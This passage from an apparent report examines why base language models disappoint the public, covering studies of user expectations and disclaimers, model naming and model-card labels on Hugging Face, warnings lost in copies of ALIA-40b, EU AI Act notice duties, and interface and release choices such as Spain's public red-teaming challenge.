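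A search engine that finds nothing returns an empty page, but a language model nearly always writes something. Someone who expects a search engine may therefore blame a false answer on bad sources, and someone who expects a person may blame it on stupidity or bad intentions. Neither expectation accounts for a model that is only continuing a document. A study of 16 people can show that such misconceptions exist, but not how common they are.

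### The effect of a flattering description

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how much a single sentence of description can change people's opinion of a chatbot. They asked Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to plan a trip by chatting with a travel bot. Before the chat, four groups each read that the bot was "modeled after" a different character. A trained professional travel assistant and a shrewd travel executive suggested high competence, while a toddler and an inexperienced teenager suggested low competence. A fifth group got no description.

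Five customer-support workers posed as the bot and typed its replies, using a fixed database of flights and hotels. They didn't know which description a participant had read. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human, which left 140. In a separate experiment, 80 other people each read one of the four descriptions and rated their interest in trying the bot, without using it.

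| Rating on a scale of 1 to 5 | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Interest in trying it (separate group) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The description of the bot's competence accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in people's intention to keep using it and 19 per cent in their willingness to cooperate. Khadpe and colleagues also compared the kinds of words in the chats and found no significant differences between the groups, even though the groups had different opinions of their conversations.

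The results on competence fit contrast theory, in which satisfaction depends on the difference between what people experience and what they expected. Describing a new model as a rival to ChatGPT implies high competence, and visitors can check that claim by asking ChatGPT the same question. The results suggest that this description would attract many more visitors and make them judge the model more harshly. Lucie's launch roughly followed that pattern, although many other things could explain its reception.

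Users can have high expectations even when they are told nothing about a chatbot's competence. The group without a description expected a usability of 2.99, almost as high as the groups that had read about a professional or an executive. The study took place two years before ChatGPT. People can now compare a new chatbot with much better assistants, so their default expectations are probably higher.

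Mildly modest labels such as "early" or "promising" may not protect a model much either. In a further experiment, Khadpe and colleagues compared five descriptions of a bot, with about 20 participants for each. The toddler description scored 4.42 for intention to keep using the bot. The young student, recent graduate and trained professional descriptions scored 3.55, 3.45 and 3.35, with no significant differences among those three. However, groups this small could easily hide a modest effect.

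The experiment has a serious limitation as a guide to failed launches because the "bot" was always a competent human. Low-competence descriptions such as "toddler" probably got high scores in large part because users were pleasantly surprised that the bot could book flights. Lucie got sums wrong, so it would not have pleasantly surprised anyone. Contrast theory still predicts that low expectations would have softened the disappointment. Khadpe and colleagues didn't test this, and they list weaker systems and failed tasks among the topics for later research.

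Warmth had a different effect from competence. When the description suggested a warm character, participants wrote 101 words on average, compared with 82 for a cold one, and stayed about four minutes longer. They were also more willing to cooperate, scoring 4.23 compared with 3.85. This matters for teams that open a demo partly to collect training data, as Meta and Linagora did, because they need patient visitors more than a large number of visitors. A warm, modest description might bring them fewer people but more useful conversations. It could also lose them a lot of publicity, since interest in trying the toddler bot was only 1.63, compared with 3.35 for the trained professional.

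### Telling people that the system makes mistakes

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tried to lower expectations more directly than a metaphor does. They used an email program that highlights sentences that request a meeting. People in a pretest expected the program to be right about 75 per cent of the time. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 50 per cent, so that it would disappoint most users, and designed three ways to prepare people for it: a gauge that stated the accuracy, a short explanation with example sentences, and a slider that let users choose between more and fewer detections.

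In the first experiment, 150 people tried the program on four emails and then saw one or more of these aids. Those who saw the gauge had just read that the program was 50 per cent accurate, but their average estimate of its accuracy fell only from about 77 to 68 per cent, about a third of the way to the stated figure.

All the participants who didn't see the gauge saw the explanation, and some also had the slider. Their average estimate rose from about 74 to 79 per cent, though Kocielnik and colleagues don't report whether the rise was statistically significant. The explanation made people feel they understood the program better, with a score of 5.90 out of 7, compared with 5.44 for people who hadn't seen it. People can apparently feel better informed and still expect too much. A developer who explains how a base model works without showing how often it fails could get the same result.

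Many participants also failed to take in what was on the screen. When asked what they had seen on the previous page, 34 of the 150 answered incorrectly. In the second experiment, 75 of 400 failed the attention checks. Participants were paid and the notice had its own page, so people would probably miss a line of small print under a chatbot's reply more often. Kocielnik and colleagues excluded everyone who failed, as is normal in such research, so their results show how a notice affects only those who notice it.

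The second experiment tested whether the aids made people more accepting of the program after they had used it to handle 20 emails. The aids had no significant effect in the main comparison. Acceptance averaged 5.40 out of 7 among people who had seen one of the aids and 5.25 among those who had seen none.

The aids raised acceptance in one of the program's two versions. Both versions were right half the time, but one missed eight meeting requests and raised two false alarms, while the other missed two requests and raised eight false alarms. Users disliked the version that missed more requests and put its accuracy at about 58 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the other, perhaps because a false alarm is easy to ignore and a missed request means more work. In the disliked version, acceptance was 5.23 with an aid and 4.56 without, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The aids made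 no significant difference in the other version.

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that preparing users helps when a system would otherwise disappoint them, as a base model does in a chat window. The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one half of the experiment, where only 23 people had seen no aid. Within that half, the slider had the clearest effect, the gauge had a weaker one, and the explanation had no significant effect. The aids did not change how accurately people handled the emails or how long they took.

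The difference between the two versions may matter as much as the notices. Users of equally accurate programs formed different opinions of their accuracy, so people evidently don't judge a system by counting its errors. This helps explain why a chatbot's benchmark scores can poorly predict how the public receives it. A few spectacular mistakes, such as an answer about cow's eggs, could outweigh many correct answers, although a study of an email program can't show how strong that effect would be for a chatbot.

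The gauge also had the advantage of giving a number, which most chatbot notices don't do. One of Galactica's four disclaimers was "Outputs may be unreliable", and readers have to guess whether one answer in a hundred is unreliable or every second one. A developer would struggle to give an honest figure for a general chatbot, because its error rate depends on what people ask.

People may also not want instructions on how to use a model. The participants in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* had guidelines for writing prompts, but some called them "not necessary" and "not useful" because it was quicker to try something and then change it. The paper compares this with the "active user paradox", the tendency of people to start using software without reading the instructions that would save them time. Visitors to a base model would probably also ignore a notice advising them to begin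 with two worked examples.

These experiments don't settle how well a standing disclaimer works in a chat window, because no participant saw a warning repeated under every reply or had to remember one for more than a few minutes. But they give reason to doubt that Linagora could have avoided the ridicule by adding a sentence to its website. The most effective aid in the disappointing version of the email program was the slider, which people could operate, and 87 per cent of those who saw it in the first experiment moved it.

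### Whether one failure taints the next project

A failed launch could also make people think worse of other AI systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, looked for this kind of effect in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants.

In one study, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. Longoni and colleagues call this stronger tendency to generalize from one algorithm to another "algorithmic transference".

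| What the second algorithm or person does | Algorithm expected to fail | Person expected to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Checks for benefit fraud (participants with a technical background) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Calculates unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, after a notice that the algorithms or people differ greatly | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The gap in the first two rows is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. In the other studies of benefits and consumer services, it was as large as 0.65 standard deviations.

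Longoni and colleagues suggest that this happens because people think of algorithms as all much the same. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing such work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. This difference accounted for most of the transference in that study. The fourth row of the table supports the explanation. Participants who read that different states' algorithms came from different contractors and "share very few similarities" expected the second algorithm to fail only slightly more often than the second person, and the remaining difference was not significant.

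Knowing more about AI did not protect people from the effect. It appeared among participants with a technical background, and it did not vary with scores on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms. The quiz did not cover everyday experience with products like Siri, so familiarity with chatbots might still matter. But telling people specifically that two systems are different seems more promising than teaching them about AI in general.

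These findings give some support to the fear that one chatbot's failure will lower people's opinion of the next. The studies show that people expect more trouble from a second algorithm than from a second person. That gap closed when participants read that the systems were different, which general distrust of algorithms would not explain. The support is still limited, because no group read about a system that had worked and nobody measured participants' opinions beforehand. The studies therefore can't show how far the first failure lowered those opinions.

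The second algorithm was also anonymous, and participants knew only its job. Someone who hears about a new chatbot usually learns who made it and can try it within a minute. First-hand experience would probably affect their opinion more than the memory of another company's failure. Longoni and colleagues tested government decisions and only suggest that the effect is likely to extend to customer service chatbots and virtual assistants.

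Three of the studies measured whether people would still apply for a public service themselves. Their willingness was 0.5 to 1 point lower, out of 7, when an algorithm had failed and another algorithm would handle their case. But expecting further errors accounted for only 24 to 30 per cent of that reluctance. Much of the rest may be a dislike of letting an algorithm decide about benefits, which people would have without any scandal. Treating the whole difference as damage done by one failure would therefore overstate that damage.

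Whom the public holds responsible also matters. In another study, 299 participants read about errors made by an algorithm, a person or a brand. They rated the chance of a similar failure elsewhere at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Participants mostly thought that people were behind the brand's errors, which may be why they considered a similar failure less likely for another brand than for another algorithm.

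If the public blames a failed launch on one organisation's bad judgment, as many critics of Galactica and Lucie did, later projects by other organisations should suffer less. An apology that blames only the model's unfinished training shifts attention from the people to the technology, which could spread the blame to other developers. The company may still prefer that apology, since people think less badly of a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did, according to earlier research that Longoni and colleagues review.

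These launches don't show lasting damage to later projects. ChatGPT became popular within weeks of Galactica's withdrawal, and Lucie's successor Luciole still had public funding. These cases can't rule out a smaller effect, since many of ChatGPT's users had probably never heard of Galactica. Politicians also generalised along national lines, which Longoni and colleagues did not study. Tivoli generalised from Lucie to the state of AI in France and Europe, and that kind of blame would not have extended to an American chatbot.

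For the makers of a later model, the most useful result is that people stopped extending blame from one system to another once they believed the systems were different. Luciole's developers could fairly say that it has a different base model from Lucie and more assistant training. But developers who tune an assistant from a base model the public has already mocked can't honestly claim that the two have very little in common, because they share the same pretraining and most of the same knowledge. These developers would have to explain that further training changes how a model responds, and the experiments didn't test whether the public would accept that as a real difference.

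## What names, model cards and the law tell people

People can check a model's name and its model card, the document its developers publish with it, to find out whether it has had assistant training. Most open models have both on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Specialists can usually work out the training stage from them, but lay readers find this harder. Lay readers often see neither, because other people copy the model and host it elsewhere without the original card.

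### Names

Developers choose model names by hand, and Hugging Face does not require them to include the training stage. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, surveyed 108 of the site's users, examined 14,296 model names, and found that the names often differed from what the users said they wanted. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted 148 naming conventions for language models, but developers had used only 20 of them for three or more models. The most common parts of a name were an identifier, the model it came from and its size. Many developers do try to convey the training method, which appeared more often in these names than in the names of other kinds of model.

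The short labels they use for this have other meanings too.

| Label | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| base | Pretrained only, as in Minerva-7B-base-v1.0 | A size, as in deberta-base-uncased |
| it | Instruction-tuned, as in Google's gemma-2-9b-it | Italian, in Minerva's language tags |
| pt | Pretrained, as in Google's gemma-3-4b-pt | Portuguese, in ALIA's data tables |
| no suffix | Pretrained only, as in ALIA-40b | Assistant, as in Qwen3-32B |

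On Hugging Face, "base model" is also the name of a field that shows which model another one came from. The parent can be at any stage of training. For example, the field for montevive's *ALIA-40b-fc-2605-NVFP4*, a compressed copy of an instruction-tuned ALIA, lists that tuned model.

Model names without a suffix are the most likely to mislead the public. BSC-LT, the Barcelona laboratory that developed ALIA, lists the models it used to generate training data and marks five Qwen3 models as "aligned", none of which has a suffix. Qwen's developers had reversed their naming from the previous generation, in which Qwen2.5-7B was the base model and the assistant had "Instruct" in its name. Someone used to Qwen3's names would mistake ALIA-40b, a base model, for an assistant.

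A suffix such as "Instruct" doesn't establish whether a model is aligned either. The same list labels Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 "aligned" but Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 only "instructed". Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 also complied with most of the harmful requests in *Refuse without Refusal*. Even specialists therefore have no agreed line between "aligned" and "instructed" models.

Software could catch some misleading names, but probably not these. Jiang and colleagues built a tool that identifies a model's type from its architecture with 94 per cent accuracy, so it can flag a name that contradicts the files. ALIA-40b and its instruct version both have 40,433,885,184 parameters in 48 layers. Assistant training changes the parameters' values but not their number or arrangement, so a tool that checks only architecture could not identify which of the two had been trained to answer questions.

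### How often model cards describe limitations

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) audited 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43 per cent, had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. A keyword search detected a section on training in 74.3 per cent of the cards and one on limitations in 17.4 per cent. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39 per cent had a limitations section.

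Developers most often filled the training sections with technical settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and with descriptions of the data. A reader could learn the batch size without finding out whether the model had learned to answer requests, so the high figure for training is less useful than it looks.

Model cards have become more common since then. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67 per cent of 1.86 million models. Half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words.

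In the largest recent audit of model cards, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to convert information about 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into standard machine-readable records. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7 per cent of the models and an assessment of safety risks for 9.8 per cent. Among text-generation models, it found limitations for 61.6 per cent of those with both a linked paper and a named dataset, but for only 6.7 per cent of those with neither.

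These figures are probably too low, because they count only what the tool could extract. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, but *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes such a section in the card for Stable Diffusion v1-4, one of the site's most popular models.

Smaller reviews give higher figures. *Learning From the Best* found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found some information on safety evaluation in roughly 65 per cent, though it was often superficial. However, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which used cards from July 2024, reports that most do not mention risks at all. The samples and methods differ too much to show a trend, but the audits that compare popular models with the rest suggest that a well-known model is more likely to have a card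 that describes some of its limits.

None of these audits counted how many model cards state whether the model has had assistant or safety training. A card could pass all of them by listing biases and benchmark scores without mentioning that the model only continues text.

### The wording of four kinds of notice

The *ALIA-40b Model Card* gives developers very good notice that the model is not an aligned assistant. Its first line warns that the model "has not undergone instruction tuning or alignment with human preferences". Further down, the card lists the intended uses as generating language or serving as a starting point for fine-tuning, and it reserves the role of general-purpose assistant for the tuned versions.

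A lay reader would get less from the warning because it uses two unexplained technical terms. It lists the consequences as output that may be "inappropriate, misleading, biased, or unsafe", which is also true of ChatGPT. It doesn't mention that the model may not answer the question, the failure that would surprise a newcomer most.

Sapienza NLP's *Model Card for Minerva-7B-base-v1.0* calls the model "a foundation model, not subject to alignment". Because "not subject to" can mean "exempt from", a reader might conclude that the model did not need alignment. Near the end, the card has a plainer notice that the model "has no moderation mechanisms". The developers also list "irrelevant or repetitive outputs" among the risks, which is closer to what a user would see than anything in ALIA's warning.

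But sapienzanlp's *Minerva-7B-instruct-v1.0*, the card for the assistant version, contains the same list of risks, word for word. Only the sentence above the list differs, calling the assistant "a chat foundation model, subject to model alignment". Anyone who skipped to the list could not tell from it which model had safety training.

The sample prompts on these two cards show the difference more clearly than the notices do. The base model's prompt is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Italy is", in Italian, and the assistant's is the question "What is the capital of Italy?" Both prompts are inside blocks of code, where few lay readers would look.

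Lightly tuned models are harder to describe. The Spanish government announced an instruction-tuned ALIA on 17 December 2025 (*The Government gives new impetus to ALIA*, 2025). In an early card for ALIA-40b-instruct, BSC-LT clearly warned that the model had "not yet undergone a full alignment procedure to ensure safety" and advised developers to add filters before using it in a product. But in the same card, BSC-LT also called it a general-purpose assistant and recommended it for "multilingual chatbots". Both statements can be true if a developer does the extra work, but a reader in a hurry may remember only the recommendation.

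Later versions did not steadily add safety training. *ALIA 40b instruct 2605*, from 2026, kept the description "general-purpose multilingual assistant" but had no alignment stage. The next version, BSC-LT's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*, had one, although its description still calls this phase "preliminary", apparently because the developers reused the older text. Someone who assumed that a newer "instruct" model is at least as safe as an older one would have been wrong about version 2605, and could have told it apart by name only from the last four digits.

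ALIA-40b-fc-2607, another version from 2026, specialises in function calling (producing commands for other software). Its developers state directly that, "unlike previous versions", it has had no alignment stage, but they do so at the end of a paragraph about long contexts and fine-tuning, and they again present the model as a general-purpose assistant in the section on intended use. The clearest wording from the same institution, BSC, is on the model card for *salamandra 7b instruct tools*. In the warning there, the developers first say that the model has had instruction tuning and then, in a separate sentence, that it "has not been aligned with human preferences".

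### What happens to the warning in copies

Few people can run ALIA-40b as BSC-LT published it, because the file is too large for a home computer. Volunteers therefore make compressed copies, which store each parameter less precisely, and upload them with their own model cards. Companies also offer the model through their own catalogues. The table shows how some of these pages label the base model.

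csala, in *ALIA-40b*, offers a compressed copy through Ollama, a program for running models at home. Webby, in *ALIA-40b-Q8_0-GGUF*, explains that the copy was a use for processors that would otherwise have been idle. The same account published roleplaiapp's *ALIA-40b-Q4_0-GGUF*, a smaller copy. DevQuasar's *BSC-LT.ALIA-40b-GGUF* consists of little more than a slogan and a link to the original.

| Page for ALIA-40b | Training stage | Warning | What a visitor may infer |
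|---|---|---|---|
| BSC-LT's original card | "base language model" | Yes | Unfinished, if the terms are familiar |
| csala | "base language model" | No | Depends on knowing the term "base" |
| Webby | Not stated | No | Nothing about training |
| roleplaiapp | Not stated; tags include "chat" and "roleplay" | Not on the file page | A chat partner |
| DevQuasar | Not stated | No | Nothing without following the link |
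| Microsoft Azure | Not stated | No | Ready for questions |

Two of these pages omit the label and could also mislead users about what the model is for. The "chat" and "roleplay" tags point users towards tasks the base model has not been trained for. Microsoft Azure marks the model "Generally available", a software term for a product that has left its trial phase. The term describes the catalogue entry, not the model's training, but next to a sample question about deep learning it could easily suggest a finished assistant.

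Automatic text on other pages adds to the confusion. A copy from TensorBlock displays the message "Unable to determine prompt format automatically" and directs the user to the original page for the correct format. A base model has no chat format, so the user may borrow one from another model. The instructions for aitups in *ALIA-40b-saor*, a copy with some parameters removed, include the heading "Run and chat with the model".

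Some uploaders may have copied the model before the warning existed. *Add link to Github repository and paper page*, a proposed edit to the original card, shows a warning box in place by June 2025, five months after the launch. Copying the model before the warning appeared would excuse leaving it out at first, but not the decision to leave the pages unchanged afterwards.

The copies matter because they can reach more people than the original. mradermacher's compressed version, *ALIA-40b-i1-GGUF*, had 1,093 downloads in one month, compared with 334 for BSC-LT's page in a different month. These numbers are small, and most of the downloads were probably by hobbyists who knew what a base model was, but anyone they shared a chatbot with might not know.

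Uploaders can preserve a warning. montevive's compressed copy of a function-calling ALIA lists "Not safety-aligned" first among its limitations and credits BSC with the information. *ALIA-40b-instruct*, a page for compressed files of the early assistant, repeats the developers' whole warning and requires people to accept conditions before downloading anything. Six or seven pages about one Spanish family of models can't show how often labels survive elsewhere, but wider studies suggest that they are often lost. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates as developers fine-tune one model from another.

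If a copy names its parent, a visitor could recover the lost information from the original card. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a named parent for 29.6 per cent of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Some of the rest have no parent, so the share that fail to name one is below 70.4 per cent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that uploaders leave more than half of the fields for licence and reuse method empty. The reuse method would show whether someone had fine-tuned a model or only compressed it. Developers rarely check such things technically. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), they verify a model's parent through its metadata and its uploader's reputation, so a mistake on one page can pass to the next.

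### What EU law requires

Two duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act might seem to fill this gap. One is to provide documents to companies that build products on a general-purpose model, and the other is to give a notice to people who talk to an AI system.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence and training data. The list does not mention instruction tuning or safety training. The general duty in Article 53 seems to require developers to mention them anyway, because they could hardly explain a base model's limitations properly otherwise. Annex XI does cover training methods, but that documentation is for regulators who request it.

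Open-source developers do not have to provide either set of documents if they release the model under a free licence and publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Training is usually estimated to take six calculations per parameter for each training token, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ for ALIA-40b, which has 40.4 billion parameters and was trained on 9.37 trillion tokens. This is well above 10²³, the European Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, but less than a quarter of the level for systemic risk. Since ALIA-40b has an open licence, its developers appear to owe companies no such documentation, and their warning goes further than the Act requires.

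These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market, such as ALIA-40b, have until August 2027 to comply with any remaining duties, including publishing a summary of the training data.

Article 50 is the only one of these rules that requires users to be told anything directly. Providers of AI systems that interact with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when they first use it, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission's 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act did not change that date. Open-source systems are not exempt. But the notice would not have helped visitors to Lucie or Galactica, who knew they were using an AI and were mistaken about what kind.

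The AI Act does not require anyone to tell the public that a model lacks assistant or safety training. A host that puts a base model behind a chat window can fully meet the Act's notice duty by stating that it is an AI. General consumer law may help in extreme cases, because EU rules forbid traders from leaving out important information that a customer needs for a purchase. A company that sold access to a base model as a finished assistant could be breaking those rules, but they apply much less clearly to a free research demo.

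### A minimal label

A label for the public could be much shorter than a model card. It needs to state whether the model has learned to answer people, whether it has learned to handle harmful requests, and what it is for. The table shows sample labels for ALIA-40b and the early ALIA-40b-instruct, based only on what BSC-LT has published.

| Question | ALIA-40b | Early ALIA-40b-instruct |
|---|---|---|
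| Has it been trained to answer you? | No. It continues your text and may not answer your question. | Yes. |
| Has it been trained to handle harmful requests safely? | No. It may produce offensive or dangerous text. | Partly. The developers have not finished this work. |
| What is it for? | Developers who want to generate text or train the model further. | Research, and developers who will add their own safety filters. |

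The column for ALIA-40b is easy to fill in from the original card, and it states the consequence that the official warning omits. The word "may" is necessary because BSC-LT's pretraining data includes the instruction collection Aya. The model will therefore probably answer some questions well, and readers would soon stop trusting a label that said its answers would be nonsense.

The early assistant is harder to label because of the word "partly". BSC-LT trained it on about 403,000 pairs of better and worse responses, 18 per cent of which concerned safety. The 2606 version used far fewer safety examples (24 per cent of about 73,000 pairs), but BSC-LT considers the smaller set much better and reports improved safety. A count of examples would therefore mislead the public, so the label has to depend on developers' own judgement of whether the work is finished, and some will judge their work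 more leniently than BSC-LT did.

The label also covers only training. Lucie's label would have had a "yes" for training in answering and, as far as its card shows, a "no" for training on harmful requests. That might have prepared visitors for the Hitler imitation, but not for the wrong sums. A fourth line on known weaknesses would have been more useful for the sums, since Lucie's card already had a caution about mathematics. Nobody has tested this wording on readers, and people often miss notices even when researchers pay them to be attentive.

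Copying is the easier problem to solve. Webby's and DevQuasar's pages omit BSC-LT's warning but keep the field naming ALIA-40b as the parent, because Hugging Face displays that field automatically. If the site stored the label's first two answers the same way, it could show them on every compressed copy whose uploader had named the parent. Fine-tuned versions would need new answers from whoever trained them, since further training can add or remove safety behaviour.

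## Interface and release choices and their effects

A label helps only the people who read it, but developers and hosts can also change what visitors can type, what the software does with their text and who can use the model. There seem to be no experiments comparing these options for a base model, so most of the evidence comes from launches. The launches differ in country, budget, model size and date as well as presentation, so a calm reception is weak evidence that any one choice worked.

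### Completion boxes and sample prompts

A completion interface has no turns and no character to talk to, so visitors can see more easily that the model is continuing their text. If a visitor had entered a half-finished worksheet, for example, Lucie's five extra questions about capital cities would have looked like a normal continuation.

A sample prompt can demonstrate a base model's behavior faster than an explanation can. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page for a base model, shows a sample output that starts with "I believe the meaning of life is to make others happy" and, a few sentences later, reads like a dating profile. A visitor who reads it learns that the model continues text and may wander off topic. Azure's page for ALIA-40b has a sample question about deep learning, which suggests that the model is built to answer questions. Replacing that question with an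 unfinished sentence would take almost no effort.

The completion box has bigger drawbacks. Many people won't know what to write in it, and some will type a question out of habit. It also doesn't prevent false or offensive content. For example, Galactica wrote about giraffes on a lunar mission when given an unfinished sentence to complete.

### Worked examples behind a chat window

BaseChat, Lin's public demo, lets users talk to a base model in a chat window. According to the demo's code on Hugging Face, the software sends the model the URIAL prompt, which contains worked examples, followed by the conversation so far and the new message. It cuts off the reply if any of three strings appears that would mark the end of the answer or the start of another exchange. With the same prompt and cutoff, Lucie's base model would probably have answered "Paris" and stopped.

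The interface sends each message to two panels, labelled "Chat with Base LLMs via URIAL" and "Chat with Aligned LLMs". By default, they run the base and instruct versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. Lin wanted people to find out what a model has learned from pretraining, and the aligned panel gives them a comparison. If both versions get a sum wrong, the base model's lack of assistant training probably doesn't explain the error. The comparison is only rough, because replies vary considerably by chance at the default temperature of 0.9 and the panels use slightly different repetition penalties.

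A demo's name can also help users recognize that they are talking to a base model. In June 2024, Lin's account changed the title of the *BaseChat* demo from "Llama 3 8b URIAL", which a newcomer would not have understood, to one that includes the words "Chat with base, untuned LLMs" (yuchenlin, 2024).

The better the hidden examples work, the more the base model looks like a finished assistant. Visitors never see it continue past its answer into another question, and they may be surprised when the second turn goes worse than the first, as it did for GPT-4-Base. Lin's labels and the second panel offset this impression. A host who copied only the hidden prompt would make visitors more likely to mistake the base model for an aligned assistant.

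### Limiting the subject or the audience

A host can restrict a model to the subject it was built for. If the page for CKIP-Llama-2-7b had accepted only texts about the Ming and Qing dynasties, it would not have encouraged users to ask about the president. A base model can't enforce the limit itself, so the host needs a form with fixed tasks or separate software that checks what people type. Lists of forbidden words work badly, as Galactica's filter showed.

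Limiting the subjects people can raise also reduces what developers learn about the questions people want to ask. Spain partly avoided this problem by giving testers a specific task. The Spanish government released ALIA-40b-instruct in December 2025, eleven months after the base model, and used it the same day in a first "ALIA Challenge", in which more than 30 people competed to get valid answers with as little computing as possible. *Más de 1.000 personas colaboran en el desafío* (Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026) describes a much larger second challenge. The challenge's online phase was open to anyone, with no technical knowledge required, and 974 people took part.

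Participants chose a category, such as hate, crime, defamation, gender bias or medical advice, and tried to get a bad answer from the model. They then either approved its reply or wrote a better one. They made 29,404 attempts, about 30 each, and proposed 1,780 answers. In March 2026, 85 people met in Barcelona to check the data and build an AI "judge" that would rate answers by the same principles.

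In this setting an offensive reply is a useful result, since everyone has come to find one. The bad answer and the participant's correction also form the kind of pair that preference training needs. But even if BSC-LT used every proposed answer in the 2606 version of the model, they would make up only about a tenth of its safety pairs. Looking for hate speech also reveals little about how the model handles a tax question. The ministry gives no count of successful attempts, so the exercise doesn't show how safe the model was.

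Sugy reports that Linagora regretted the "premature" launch of lucie.chat. After closing it, the company planned to continue with a private test instead. It does not seem to have published any results, so it is unclear whether the test took place. By March 2025, its plans again included an open platform.

During a private test, someone may leak the model, as happened with LLaMA, and a small circle of colleagues may be too kind or too similar to one another to find the worst failures. But even a few testers can catch obvious errors like CKIP-Llama-2-7b's.

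Developers can also choose whom to invite to an open website. A Portuguese research group announced its chatbot Evaristo.ai on the mailing list of LREC, a conference on language resources, called it a "first test version" and asked for help with testing. The developers of Latxa, a Basque assistant, held a public arena, where people compare answers from different models. HiTZ's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2* reports that the previous version came third, behind Claude and GPT-4. An arena ranks models from many comparisons, so it summarizes a model much more fairly than a screenshot of its worst answer. Arenas suit a tuned model like Latxa better than a base model, which would probably lose most of its comparisons.

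### Releasing an assistant with the base model

If developers publish an assistant on the same day as the base model, people who want a chatbot can use the assistant. Comparing the two names also helps people understand what each model is. This works best when the documentation for the less finished version directs people to the other. The *Poro 2 70B SFT Model Card*, for a Finnish model with instruction tuning but no preference training, opens with a note that "most users should use Poro 2 70B Instruct instead" and describes the SFT version as mainly for researchers.

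The main drawbacks of releasing a base model and an instruct version together are the delay and the need for instruction data that small teams lack. A simultaneous release also doesn't guarantee a model suited to the public. Lucie had an instruct version from the start, but it was too lightly tuned.

Minerva is an example of a slower release. In November 2024, seven months after releasing the base model that Hugging Face complained about, its developers announced a 7-billion-parameter version tuned to follow instructions in Italian. According to Sapienza University of Rome's *The Italian way to future chatbots*, the public could use the tuned model on a website at once, but would be able to download it only weeks later, after a test phase. The first version most people could try was therefore instruction-tuned.

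Minerva's developers also got the kind of data that Meta and Linagora had hoped to collect. Babelscape, a company that grew out of the university, launched ChatMinerva with the university in 2026. It reports that conversations from the public use of Minerva 7B "significantly improved" the new assistant, though it gives no figures. ChatMinerva can search the web and read images, and a separate component checks its inputs and outputs.

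Journalists still tested ChatMinerva against ChatGPT. In *How does ChatMinerva respond?*, an article in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Longo asked it an old riddle: if a brick weighs a kilo plus half a brick, how much does it weigh? ChatMinerva confidently answered 1.5 kilos. The correct answer is two kilos, since x = 1 + x/2. When Longo asked it for an article on a topic, it summarised a news item instead.

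The article is gentler than the coverage of Lucie, and its advice to readers is to judge each model for what it is. In it, Antonio Cisternino, an AI researcher at the University of Pisa, attributes ChatMinerva's errors to the model's small size. Size is probably part of the cause, but Longo recalls that GPT-3, which had 25 times as many parameters as Minerva 7B, used to fail the same riddle, so better training must account for some of the progress since then. Because ChatMinerva was released as a tuned model, a lack of assistant training can't excuse its errors, and critics and defenders can at least argue about how well it works as an assistant.

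### Output filters and models trained on old books

An output filter is separate software that checks a model's reply before the visitor sees it. It addresses a lack of safety training, though developers of finished assistants also use it. Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT* warns that its models have had limited safety training and come without ChatGPT's response filtering. A filter can't correct a wrong sum or stop a base model from rambling, and it may block legitimate material.

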